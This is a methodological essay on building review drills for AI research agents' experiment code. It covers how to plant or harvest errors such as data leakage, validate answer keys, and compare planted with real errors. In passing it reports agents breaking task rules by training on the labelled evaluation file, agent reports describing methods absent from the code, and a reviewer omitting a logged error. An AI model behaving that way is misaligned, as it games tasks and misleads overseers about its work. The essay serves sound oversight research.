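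| | Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Requested bugs | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average number of files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Share that Claude Sonnet 4 could fix | 67% | 55% | 41% |

An AI model sorted the bugs into ten kinds. The mix of kinds among the induced errors was similar to that among bugs from human programmers. Most of the requested bugs were of two kinds, both involving stored or shared data that changes unexpectedly, probably because all five examples in the instructions were of that sort.

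However, the requested bugs were closer to the real ones in size and difficulty. Sonwane and colleagues see the greater difficulty of induced errors as an advantage, and it may be one for training an agent, but it is not evidence that the errors are realistic. Which kind is harder also depends on the model fixing them, because GPT-4o, a weaker model, fixed 19% of the induced errors and only 13% of the requested bugs.

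The answer key can also record an improvement as a bug. One project in the collection has a test that fails on purpose when somebody makes the project's colours easier to read, with a message that begins "congrats, you improved a contrast!". The agent made such an improvement, and it went into the collection as a bug. Sonwane and colleagues' outline of the procedure also shows that when no test failed, they asked the agent to keep changing the code until one did. An organiser should leave that step out, because an agent that has to continue until something breaks is no longer doing an ordinary task.

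To induce the leak, an organiser would give an agent the example script's task and let it write the code. The data should be unsplit, so that the agent has a chance to introduce the leak. The organiser would then rerun each script several times with shuffled grades, and someone would read the scripts that still do better than guessing.

If 7% of runs contain a leak, as in the repositories that Shen and colleagues audited, getting ten leaks takes about 10/0.07 ≈ 143 runs. A paper cost $1,120 in the first run of Tang and colleagues' system, and at that price 143 runs would cost about $160,000. A task as small as the example would cost far less, and the same runs would also produce other errors. The organiser can save more by having the agent write only part of the script. *SWE-Hub* has a mode that hides the body of one function and makes a model write it again from the surrounding file. The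 organiser could similarly delete the lines that split the data and select the features, and have an agent fill the gap many times.

The organiser can't choose which errors the agent makes, and better agents make fewer of them. Sonwane and colleagues expect that strong models may eventually stop breaking things when they add features, and suggest using a weaker model to produce the bugs. A weaker model would be a poor substitute in a review drill, because different models make different mixes of errors.

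### Real errors, left in place or moved

The organiser can also go through runs that agents have already done for other purposes. Auditors search the runs, confirm each error and write down what is wrong, and the reviewers then get the original run record, with nothing artificial in it. Most of the effort goes into auditing, and the yield can be small. For example, Shen and colleagues' search of 96 repositories would supply seven leaks.

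Harvested errors include only those that someone found, so it helps to find some without reading the code. A run with shuffled grades, or an accuracy higher than label noise should allow, can reveal a leak that every reader missed.

An organiser who needs more leaks than the audit found, or needs them in particular hosts, can move a real error into another run, but much can go wrong in the process. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* examined 305 faults that researchers had taken from forum posts and code repositories and rebuilt as test cases. Only 47 used realistic training data and matched the source in their faulty code, fix and data.

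In one case, a forum user's model for predicting the toxicity of chemicals returned zero whenever the right answer was negative, because its last layer couldn't output negative numbers. The researchers who rebuilt the case took the correct answers listed in the post, arranged them in eight columns and trained the model on those instead of the original data. Their version keeps the faulty layer but not the prediction task that made it a mistake. In another case, a user had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. The rebuilt fix corrects this but also changes two activation functions and the batch size, so an answer key based on it would include changes unrelated to the error.

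Even an exact copy of a real error can lose the surrounding choices that made the error look reasonable. Suppose an agent works with two million features that take an hour to load. It selects 20 of them once, saves them to a file and starts every later experiment from that file, so the split comes after the selection. The leak is a side effect of a sensible way to save time, and the log, file names and comments are all consistent with that purpose. The organiser then copies the order of the steps into the example script, where 2,000 features load in a moment. Selecting first no longer saves any meaningful time, and a reviewer may find the leak just because the order looks odd.

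The organiser can preserve more of the original by moving the decision that causes the leak instead of moving lines of code. To do this, the organiser chooses a host that is slow to load, adds the file of selected features and lets an agent do the rest of the experiment. The code, log and report will then be consistent with the leak, because the agent produced them while working with it. Sometimes the agent will notice the leak and fix it, and the organiser will have to try again.

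### Comparing the five methods

| Method | Realism | Answer key | Main cost | The leak in the example script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation operators | Kinds can come from real faults, but the form is uniform | Exact change known, harm uncertain | Writing operators, repeated training | Needs a new operator |
| Patterns from past bugs | Good for small edits in a suitable place | Exact change known, harm uncertain | Collecting past fixes | Possible if a past leak supplies the pattern |
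| Request to a language model | Depends on the instructions and the model's habits | Exact change known, harm uncertain | Checking the results | Easy to request |
| Ordinary task for an agent | Real errors, though the task may be artificial | Someone has to find and confirm each error | Many runs | About one in 14 runs, if 7% leak |
| Harvested errors left in place | Real, but only errors that someone found | Confirmed errors, possibly with others | Auditing | Not possible unless an agent made it there |
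| Harvested errors moved to a new host | Real error in a setting that may not suit it | Known if the copy is faithful | Auditing, finding a suitable host | Possible, but needs a reason to select first |

Combining methods makes sense. For example, an organiser can show a model several harvested leaks and have it recreate them in hosts where they could plausibly arise. The organiser then controls the kind and number of bugs, and the model has better examples than a one-line menu entry. Induced errors are most useful for kinds of bug that are hard to describe in advance.

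### Filling a quota

An organiser with an estimate of how often each kind of error occurs can use it to set quotas for planted bugs. If 30% of errors are leaks, a drill with 40 planted bugs needs 12 leaks. The organiser then chooses a kind of bug, finds code where it could arise, plants it and reruns the experiment.

The organiser has to choose the kind of bug before choosing the host. Suppose half of the bugs should be leaks and half unfair baselines. All 100 available hosts have a tuned baseline, but only 20 have a step that could leak. If the organiser picks a host at random and then picks at random among the kinds that fit it, they will plant a leak only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time.

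Each kind of bug also needs a host where it does harm. The selection leak needs one with many more features than the selector keeps. If a drill uses all 100 hosts and ten of the 20 suitable ones contain leaks, reviewers may start to suspect every script that selects features. Adding more clean hosts of this type makes the leaks less predictable.

After planting the bug, the organiser reruns everything from the changed step onwards, so that the logs and results come from the faulty code. An agent that doesn't know about the bug then writes the report from the new results. If the bug has no effect, the organiser should try the same kind in another host. Otherwise the kinds that are easy to plant will be overrepresented in the drill. For example, if half of the attempted leaks fail but only a tenth of the unfair baselines do, a drill built from equal numbers of attempts at each will contain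 about 36% leaks (0.5/(0.5 + 0.9)).

### Errors without a faulty line

Some errors can't be planted by editing one place. For example, if an agent never ran a strong baseline, no line of code is wrong. To create this error, the organiser can start with a run that includes the baseline and remove it from the code, configuration, log, result files and report. Taking the baseline out of the plan and having an agent repeat the run is safer, because traces of it are easy to miss when editing a finished run.

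In the example, tuned ridge regression beats the network. If the organiser removes the ridge regression and leaves only a rule that always guesses the most common grade, the network looks like a success. The organiser knows that a simple method beats the network, because the original run contains the score. With a harvested run, someone would have to build the missing baseline to find out whether it changes the conclusion. The answer key should name the missing baseline and explain why the study needed it, since reviewers can reasonably disagree about which comparisons are necessary.

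Shen and colleagues found four repositories whose reports described a method that was missing from the code. The easiest way to imitate this is to add a false claim to the report, such as that the score is an average over five networks when the script trains only one. This requires no change to the code and no rerun of the experiment. But a real error of this kind may also leave traces in other files. For example, an agent might plan five networks, run out of memory, train one and later write the report from its plan. The configuration would then still specify five networks, and the log would contain the failed attempt. To produce such traces, the organiser can give an agent a tight time limit and a plan that includes a hard-to-build component, then keep the runs where the report describes the component but the code lacks it.

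The answer key for these errors should describe the mismatch between the text and the code instead of giving a line number, and the organiser should accept any answer that identifies it. One reviewer may object to the sentence about five networks and another may point out that the script trains only one, but both have found the same error.

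## Checking that a planted bug does harm and that clean code is clean

The answer key of a review drill can be wrong in two ways. A planted bug may be harmless, in which case a reviewer loses a point for correctly ignoring it. An item that the key lists as clean may also contain a real error, and a reviewer who reports it is then marked as raising a false alarm. Suppose ten of 40 planted bugs are harmless, and a reviewer finds 18 of the 30 harmful ones and ignores the ten harmless ones. The reviewer has found 60% of the bugs that matter but scores 18/40, or 45%.

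### Equivalent mutants

Mutation testers call a program with a harmless planted bug an equivalent mutant if it behaves exactly like the original on every input. For example, changing `pred.squeeze(1) - target` to `target - pred.squeeze(1)` in the example script's loss produces an equivalent mutant, because the loss squares the difference. No test can tell such a mutant apart from the original, and no general procedure can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent.

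This is tolerable when the goal is to write tests. The system in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) shows engineers only tests that have already killed a mutant, so equivalent mutants waste computing time but engineers never see them. In a review drill, however, the reviewer reads the mutants themselves, including any equivalent ones.

The organiser of a drill only has to check whether the bug does harm in its host, not whether it could do harm on some conceivable input, which makes the question easier. The metric bug, for example, is not an equivalent mutant, but it is harmless in a host where all batches are the same size. The question is harder in other ways, because training is random, a difference can be too small to matter, and some serious flaws don't change the result at all.

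### Which leaks do damage

Some leaks hardly change the results, although textbooks treat leakage as always wrong. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran clean and leaky versions of the same experiments on up to 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes. Roth scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Leak | Average change in AUC |
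|---|---|
| Normalising the features before the split | 0.000 |
| Compressing the features (PCA) before the split | +0.001 |
| Scaling, encoding and PCA, all before the split | −0.007 |
| Selecting features before the split, typical datasets | +0.001 |
| The same, with more than one feature per ten rows | +0.018 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, test rows included | +0.021 |
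| Choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test data | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Normalising uses only the average and spread of each feature, and including the test rows barely changes those. The leaks with large effects mostly use the test labels. They include early feature selection in hosts with many features, such as the example script, which has 2,000 features and 550 rows. Duplicating rows of the rarer class to balance the data can also have a large effect. When Roth did this, AUC rose by 0.25 with 50 rows and by 0.07 with 2,000.

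In a second experiment in the same study, choosing the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model for every seed. The gain from choosing a configuration on the test data persists in large datasets, but Roth attributes most of it there to real differences between the models. Roth planted all these leaks, so the leaks that agents produce may have different effects.

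The effects of several leaks aren't additive either. Roth combined four leaks in one experiment, and in the median dataset their joint effect was only 3% of the sum of their separate effects. An organiser who plants several leaks in one host therefore can't infer from their joint effect that each one does harm.

The same kind of leak can have very different effects even within one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a model that predicts flight delays. In five of 312 runs, the agent broke the rules by computing features from the batch of flights it had to score. These runs had AUCs from 0.7116 to 0.8036. The starting code scored 0.7148 and the best run that kept to the rules scored 0.7695, so a run with this flaw could score below the starting code or above every run that kept to the rules. Average effects help an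 organiser choose which leaks to try, but each leak still needs to be tested in its own host code.

### Running the clean and the flawed script

To test the leak in the example script, the organiser runs the clean and the leaky version with several seeds. Both versions get the same seed each time, and therefore the same split and starting weights. Here are invented results for five seeds, as the number of correct predictions out of 110:

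| Seed | Ridge, clean | Ridge, leaky | Network, clean | Network, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 78 | 63 | 76 |
| 1 | 71 | 80 | 69 | 79 |
| 2 | 62 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | 69 | 79 | 64 | 78 |
| 4 | 67 | 76 | 68 | 74 |
| Mean | 67 | 78 | 65 | 76 |

The leak gives ridge regression 12, 9, 15, 10 and 9 extra correct answers. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation 2.55, so a 95% interval for the average gain is

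$$11\pm 2.78\times\frac{2.55}{\sqrt5}\approx 11\pm 3.2,$$

or about 7 to 13 percentage points. This interval is somewhat too narrow, because the five splits reuse the same 550 rows. Roth found that 95% intervals computed in this way from overlapping cross-validation folds contained the right value only about 70% of the time. But a gain this large is clearly not seed noise.

The leak raises ridge's measured accuracy from 61% to 71%, but ridge leads the network by two correct answers on average with or without the leak. The leak therefore invalidates a claim that ridge is 71% accurate, but it does little harm if the report claims only that ridge does better than the network. The answer key should name the claim that the bug invalidates.

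In the clean runs, ridge's lead across the five seeds is 3, 2, 1, 5 and −1, which is too variable to establish a winner. A reviewer could rightly object to a claim in a clean report that ridge is better if that claim is based on one seed.

Researchers who build collections of faulty training programs use a stricter form of this test. For *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) trained each original program and each mutant 15 times, and kept a mutant only if the difference in accuracy was statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation. An upper limit on the harm is also useful, because a bug that ruins the result would no longer be a silent error in a drill. *muPRL* (2024), a tool for reinforcement learning, classes a mutant as trivial if it fails in more than 90% of the situations that the original handles.

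A threshold of half a standard deviation defines harm relative to seed noise, which may have little to do with how serious a bug is. A shift of 0.0001 in accuracy is enough to count as harm if the standard deviation between runs is only 0.0002, while a serious error can fall below the threshold if training is very noisy.

The result can also depend on which trained models happen to be sampled. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) repeated a test of this kind many times, each time drawing 20 trained models per version from a larger pool. Deleting 9% of the training data counted as harmful in 45% of the comparisons, and deleting 19% counted as harmful in 85%. When they compared correct models with other correct models, the test reported harm 6% of the time. They recommend estimating how likely the test is to detect a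 mutant instead of giving a yes or no.

A rule of thumb that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use shows why borderline cases are so unstable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, one needs about

$$\frac{16\,\mathrm{sd}^2}{\mathrm{gap}^2}$$

runs of each version. For a gap of half a standard deviation, that makes 64 runs, far more than 15. An organiser can save runs by using only bugs with large effects, but those may also be easier for reviewers to notice.

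The check should rerun the same code rather than ask an agent to do the task again. In the flight study, retraining a finished program changed its AUC by about 0.0002, while the typical standard deviation between an agent's attempts at the task was 0.0107. With that much variation between attempts, detecting a shift of 0.005 would take about 73 runs of each version.

Averaging over seeds is the wrong test for the metric bug. If the rows are in random order, the small batch is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the average error is zero and the bug looks harmless. But the individual scores are much less reliable. For a model with true accuracy $p$, the variance of the reported score is

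$$\frac{p(1-p)}{4}\left(\frac1{100}+\frac1{10}\right)=0.0275\,p(1-p),$$

compared with $p(1-p)/110\approx 0.0091\,p(1-p)$ for the correct function. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.7 times as large. The organiser should apply both functions to the saved predictions of the run that reviewers will see. This requires no retraining, and seed noise doesn't enter into it.

### False claims with correct numbers

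A test based on scores would discard some serious bugs as harmless. An audit by Shen and colleagues included eight repositories whose code contradicted the report but reproduced its numbers. Rerunning the experiments would have missed all eight, but the group's own auditor, ReAgent, detected seven by comparing the report with the code.

In five runs of the flight study, the agent broke the rules by adding the labelled evaluation file to its training data. The resulting programs scored 0.7855 to 0.8293 on a million flights that no agent had seen. These scores are genuine, since more data from the right year may have improved the models. But the scores don't show that the agent found a better way to train on the permitted data, which was the task.

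For bugs like these, the organiser should write down the claim before planting anything, then check whether the experiment still supports it after planting the bug. Sometimes this check can be mechanical. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest changing the other rows in a batch and seeing whether the prediction for one row changes, which exposes features computed from the batch regardless of their effect on the score. In most cases, though, somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and people can disagree.

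### When harm is a matter of judgement

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tampered with written experiment designs rather than code in *Tampered ML*, so they had nothing to run and had to rely on judgement throughout. Their benchmark contains 1,858 pairs, each with a design from a published paper and a copy with one planted flaw.

The experiment designs came from prominent papers at three machine learning conferences. A language model listed the facts of one experiment, such as its data, metrics and controls, and marked as unspecified anything the paper left out. It then turned the list into a design, typically about 1,050 words long. Further model calls checked the list against the paper and the design against the list.

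To plant the flaw, the model first planned a change of method from the list of facts and only then edited the text to carry it out. This was meant to keep the change from being merely one of style. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text, or about 21 words. Each pair then had to pass four gates, with one chance of repair:

- The changed detail must really differ from the paper, and not match another version of the same experiment.
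- The edit must change what a researcher would do, so that no single implementation fits both designs.
- A reader must be able to find the flaw without consulting the paper.
- Nothing in the wording may reveal which design is the altered one.

Finally, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, leaving the 1,858.

Requiring that no implementation fit both designs rules out equivalent mutants in this setting, but it doesn't ensure that the edited experiment is worse. To check that, 92 people with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs of designs, with one person per pair. They chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. For most of the pairs they rejected, they agreed that the edit changed the method but didn't think it clearly made the experiment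 worse.

| Strong models that solved the pair | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid | Pairs in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 79 | 52 (66%) | 290 |
| One | 43 | 32 (74%) | 229 |
| Two | 47 | 44 (94%) | 376 |
| All three | 41 | 38 (93%) | 963 |

The reviewers saw a disproportionate number of hard pairs. Weighting the four rows by the last column gives an estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

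The table also shows that selecting for hard items lets in more invalid ones. Three strong models can all fail on a pair because the flaw is subtle or because there isn't one, so keeping only such pairs collects both kinds. About 66% of the pairs that all three models failed were valid, compared with 93% of the pairs that at least two models solved. If a reviewer working through 100 items like the hardest ones found 60% of the valid flaws and flagged nothing in the invalid ones, the drill would record a recall of only about 40%.

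The 86% may be slightly too high, because reviewers judged each flaw after reading an explanation of it. In 73 cases the reviewer had preferred the altered design, but in 46 of these they then accepted the flaw as valid. They may have overlooked a real problem or deferred to the explanation, and with one reviewer per pair there is no way to tell which. When reviewers had chosen the original design, they judged 114 of 123 flaws valid and none invalid. An organiser could admit only flaws that an expert recognises without help, but this would exclude some real flaws that are hard to see.

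Only 2.8% of the planted flaws are leakage, so the overall figure is weak evidence about leakage, even in written designs. An organiser who plants bugs in code can at least run the code, and then needs human judgement mainly where the scores are inconclusive.

### Real errors in clean items

The original in a *Tampered ML* pair can have flaws, as long as it is better than the altered copy. A drill that counts false alarms, however, needs clean items, which are surprisingly hard to make.

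*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes 74 small packages, each with a tested scientific program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a short report. All passed automatic consistency checks, and rerunning the programs gave the reported values. But in a pilot, an AI auditor correctly objected that no file in the package performed the run described in the report. After the pilot, every package included the missing script, which had to reproduce the log exactly.

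In the main test, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 corrected packages, and eight of these flags were right because the packages still contained real errors. Some reports named a file as the source of the program's inputs, which were in fact written directly into the code. Others gave a number without the unit specified in the program's documentation. The remaining four flags rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that didn't exist. The false alarm rate is 16% if all 12 flags are counted as false alarms, and 6% (4 of 66) if the eight faulty packages are excluded. Models rather than people made these judgements, but a false statement about an input file is easy to verify.

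Collections of faulty programs can have the same problem. Jahan took the original programs from a question-and-answer site for programmers and repaired them until they ran. The dataset labels 4,382 training runs of these programs as correct, but Jahan checked only that the programs ran and trained, not that they did the right thing.

The problem is likely to be much larger for research agents. If 29% of agents' repositories contain an inconsistency, as in the audit by Shen and colleagues, about 15 of 50 unchecked hosts would contain one. The audit covered only 96 repositories, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 21% to 39%, or 10 to 19 of the 50 hosts.

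Suppose an organiser uses 50 such hosts as clean items, but 15 of them contain real errors. A reviewer wrongly flags seven of the 35 sound hosts, a false-alarm rate of 20%, and correctly flags nine of the 15 flawed ones. The drill counts all 16 flags as false alarms, which gives a rate of 32%. A better reviewer who makes the same seven mistakes but correctly flags 12 of the flawed hosts gets a false-alarm rate of 38%.

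Screening the hosts first removes most of the flawed ones. Going by the scores that Shen and colleagues report, ReAgent flagged 39 of the 96 repositories, including 23 of the 28 with an inconsistency. Discarding the flagged repositories leaves 57, five of them flawed, so 50 hosts drawn from these would contain four or five flawed ones, compared with 15 without screening. Screening also discards 16 sound repositories, and a person still has to read the rest.

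A host isn't necessarily flawed if a rerun gives a different number. One repository reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the auditor could obtain only 30.66. The full experiment needed a model file, and the file in the repository was actually a web page saved under the model's name. Nobody could tell from this whether the original result was right. Such a host is unsuitable as a clean item, but it doesn't belong on the list of errors either.

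### Scoring errors that nobody planted

Some real errors will survive any screening, so the organiser needs rules for handling them before the drill begins. Reviewers should state where the problem is, what is wrong and which claim it affects. If they only mark an item as flawed, a reviewer who finds a real error but misses the planted bug gets credit for finding the bug they missed.

Someone who doesn't know which reviewer made the report should then check every finding that isn't in the answer key, using the same tests of harm as for planted bugs. There are three possible outcomes:

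- If the error is real, it isn't a false alarm, and it doesn't count towards recall on planted bugs either. The organiser lists it separately and stops using the item as a clean one for every reviewer, including those who missed the error.
- If the finding is wrong, it is a false alarm.
- If nobody can settle the matter, the organiser leaves it open and reports a range.

Checks can leave many cases open. In another part of *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the auditor flagged 20 of 150 short programs that had passed all their tests. For nine of the 20, the auditor's comments contained no usable input. The study ran the other 11 and their reference solutions on the inputs the auditor had named. Two programs gave different answers from the reference, and nine gave the same answers. Even a different answer doesn't prove an error, because the task description may allow both.

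In the drill with 50 supposedly clean hosts, suppose the organiser confirms nine of the 16 flags, refutes four and can't settle three. Removing the nine flawed hosts leaves 41. If the three unsettled flags are mistakes, the false-alarm rate is 7/41, or 17%. If they are right, removing those three hosts as well makes the rate 4/38, or 11%. Both rates are far below the 32% (16/50) under the original answer key, though the 41 hosts still include six with real errors that this reviewer missed.

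A harmless planted bug should not count against a reviewer who reports it or one who dismisses it. If an agent normalised the data before the split, for example, one reviewer may correctly report it, and another may notice it and decide, probably also correctly, that it makes no difference. The organiser should record such findings as minor and leave them out of both recall and the false-alarm rate.

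## Whether planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones

Once the answer key is sound, an organiser can measure the realism term in the earlier decomposition as reviewers' recall on planted errors of one kind minus their recall on real errors of the same kind. Recall also depends on the host code, the reviewers and the scoring, so the best evidence comes from studies that keep these the same for planted and real errors.

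### Forty-two hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) came close to this with short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of its 42 designs had a specification, a correct module, a faulty module that a language model wrote while trying to meet the specification, and a mutant of the correct module with one small change. Twelve AI models reviewed the modules one at a time and judged whether each was correct. They could read the specification but not run the code.

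The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, one missed the same number of each, and one missed a single mutant and no real bugs. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed nine real bugs, but the other eleven still missed 19 real bugs and only five mutants.

Mahmud got p < 0.001 on McNemar's test, which takes the cases where a model caught one bug in a pair and missed the other, and checks whether they are split too unevenly to be chance. This probably overstates the certainty, because the test assumes that all 504 pairs are independent, but the twelve models judged the same 42 real bugs. A few tricky modules could account for many of the misses.

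The models caught 98.2% of the mutants and 94.4% of the real bugs. That gap is less than four percentage points, but it could hardly be larger when the models catch nearly everything. They caught 55 mutants for each one they missed, compared with 17 real bugs for each one they missed, so the odds of catching a mutant were about 3.2 times as high. If that ratio also held for a reviewer who finds half of all real errors, that reviewer would find 76% of the mutants. The ratio may not hold, but a gap of four points among very strong reviewers is compatible with a much larger gap among weaker ones.

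Mahmud's tentative explanation is that a mutant changes one visible token, whereas a model's bug is embedded in code generated to look right. But the study can't separate the effect of the bug from that of the code around it, because the mutants are edits of the correct module and the real bugs come in modules a model wrote from scratch. Some of the correct modules may also be in the reviewers' training data, in which case a mutant would look like familiar text with one word wrong.

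The miss rate also depended on the type of mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses involved swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The models missed these swaps 5.0% of the time, almost as often as real bugs, and missed the other types only 0.8% of the time. A different mix of types could have made the gap between mutants and real bugs much smaller.

Labeling errors had distorted the first results. In six of the 120 original pairs, the "buggy" module had the same logic as the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator handles time, for example when an explicit delay made the right output arrive after the test had checked for it. These six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those misses came from three modules with delays. Harmless code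 labeled as buggy can therefore make real bugs look harder to find than they are, as it can with planted bugs.

The direction of the result is more likely than its size to apply to machine learning code. The modules are 6 to 134 lines long and come with a specification of what they should do, but a reviewer has no such specification for judging whether an agent tuned its baseline fairly. The real bugs all make their modules fail a simulation, whereas a silent error can pass every test the agent runs. The reviewers were AI models without a run record, so the result may not hold for people who can read the logs.

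### An older comparison with fuzzers

Bundt and colleagues compared real and planted bugs within the same programs. They ran eight fuzzers, which are tools that find bugs automatically, for more than 80 years of computing time in total. The fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, but none of its 28 known real bugs. In the database SQLite, they found 24 of 56 planted bugs and none of the 18 real ones.

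This gap is far larger than Mahmud's, but fuzzers don't read code, so bugs are hard for them to find for different reasons than for a reviewer. The real bugs had also survived until release, and the planted ones were not selected that way. Planted bugs can also be too hard to find. In an image decoder, Bundt and colleagues used 97 bugs planted at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached. The fuzzers found one of them, and some of the others may be impossible to trigger.

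### Why separate studies can't be subtracted

In some studies of scientific code, AI reviewers catch planted flaws easily. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Chelate and Heuer (2026) found that language models detected almost all planted flaws in statistical workflows but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) planted 65 defects in analysis tools. Automatic checks stopped 18, and an AI reviewer rejected 46 of the remaining 47. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. Rejecting changes at random at that rate would still have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects.

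Results on real errors can look poor by comparison. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors that authors had acknowledged in 83 published papers. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched one of the 91.

The 77-point difference between Zhou's 98% and the 21% reported by Son and colleagues does not measure how much harder real errors are to find, because the two studies used different kinds of errors and different models. Of the 91 real errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated figures and only two concerned the set-up of an experiment. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs and none of the duplicated figures, so the mix of errors alone could move its score by tens of points. The models Son and colleagues tested were from spring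 2025.

The studies also differ in what they count as a success. Zhou's reviewer only had to reject the faulty code, while Son and colleagues required the right location and the right description. Such a rule can change the score considerably, as *From Prose to Properties* (2026) shows. An AI judge checked research claims against evidence that contained 553 planted faults, and scored 62%. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge had correctly refuted the claim by pointing to a different comparison. Counting those as successes would raise its score to 85%.

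A different choice of studies, such as the following two, would reverse the conclusion and make planted errors seem harder to find than real ones. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer mentioned the planted error in only 27% of 115 papers. In some of the other papers, the system had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model that was given a paper on gesture recognition found its real flaw, a form of leakage in which the training and test data were not independent.

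Organisers also have a lot of control over how hard a planted flaw is to find. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an AI auditor that could query medical prediction models but not see inside them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same flaw, a reversal of the risk factor with the smallest effect of all those reversed. If more of the reversed effects had been that small, the auditor might have scored much lower, even though the flaws were no more or less realistic.

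### Real and planted mismatches in one study

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested the same 22 models on real and planted mismatches between papers and their code. The 92 real ones came from complaints on GitHub and from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. GPT-5 made the 543 planted ones by editing the code of other papers, usually changing a few lines in one file.

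Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini each found 46.7% of the real mismatches, but they found 56.4% and 64.3% of the planted ones, respectively. GPT-5 found the most planted mismatches, 70.0%, but it had planted them itself.

The gaps of 10 and 18 points are easier to interpret than a difference between separate studies, because the models and instructions were the same, but the papers and code were different. The real mismatches are mostly from artificial intelligence, whereas 47% of the planted ones are from outside computer science, where the code is typically shorter and the models did better. In 78% of the planted cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes, compared with 55% of the real ones. The models were worse at noticing steps in the code that the paper never mentions, and such omissions make up half of the real cases from reproduction reports.

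The planted mismatches may also have been easier to find for a different reason. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper and left only the code, the best models' recall fell by 48% on real mismatches but only 31% on planted ones. The models could evidently find many planted mismatches without the text that the code contradicted. Descriptions left in the repository may have helped them, or the edits may have looked odd even without the paper.

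Across the 22 models, recall on real and planted mismatches correlated at 0.94. Baumgärtner and Gurevych conclude that planted mismatches rank models reliably, but recommend real ones for measuring absolute performance. That recommendation is clearly right, since the correlation would be perfect even if every model's recall were exactly 20 points higher on planted mismatches than on real ones.

The ranking is less reliable when reviewers are close in ability. The models' recall on planted mismatches ranged from 5% to 70%, so a high correlation mainly reflects the difference between strong and weak models. Among the top models, GPT-5 led on planted mismatches, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini led on real ones. An organiser comparing trained reviewers is more likely to face small differences like those among the top models.

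### Eight people and 36 errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how well human reviewers find planted errors. The researchers had AI agents write a paper about an agent's project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then planted 36 errors in the text. Eight participants had one hour each to find errors. Four received the paper and the code, and could not use AI tools. The other four also received the project's detailed records and an AI agent that could search everything and answer questions.

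In the first group, one person found one planted error and the rest found none, a recall of 0.7%. People in the second group found 3.5 each on average, a recall of 10%. Planted errors are therefore not always easy for people to find.

The low figures depend partly on the design, though. Language models had proposed 75 errors and rated their difficulty. Queen and colleagues removed the easy ones, then the duplicates and those that seemed almost impossible to find in the time available. Selecting errors by difficulty partly determines the recall a study measures. With 36 errors in an hour, a participant also had only 100 seconds per error, including the time to read the paper and the code.

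In a separate test, Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors lists of 50 claims from another project, half of them falsified, along with the records. The best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Checking a list of claims is much easier than reading a paper and deciding what to check, and the auditors were AI models rather than people, so the contrast is weak evidence of how realistic either set of errors was.

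The human study can't show whether real errors would have been harder to find, because it measured recall only on planted ones. The first group reported 21 problems, 20 of which matched no planted error, and the second reported 33, of which 19 matched none. Some of these unmatched reports may have been false alarms, and others may have been real errors in the paper or the code.

### An error in the report and an error in the code

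Queen and colleagues changed the paper and left the code as it was, which tests a different skill from finding an error in the code. In the earlier example, ridge regression gets 61% accuracy with the clean script and 71% with the leaky one. An organiser can make the report claim 71% by using the leaky script, or by keeping the clean script and changing the figure in the report.

One way to plant the error is to keep the clean script and change the number in the report from 61% to 71%. The log still contains 61%, so a reviewer can find the error by comparing the two numbers, without knowing what leakage is. The other way is to plant the leak in the script and rerun everything. The log and the report then both contain 71%, and running the script again gives the same result. To find this error, a reviewer has to notice that the feature selection uses the test grades and understand why it shouldn't.

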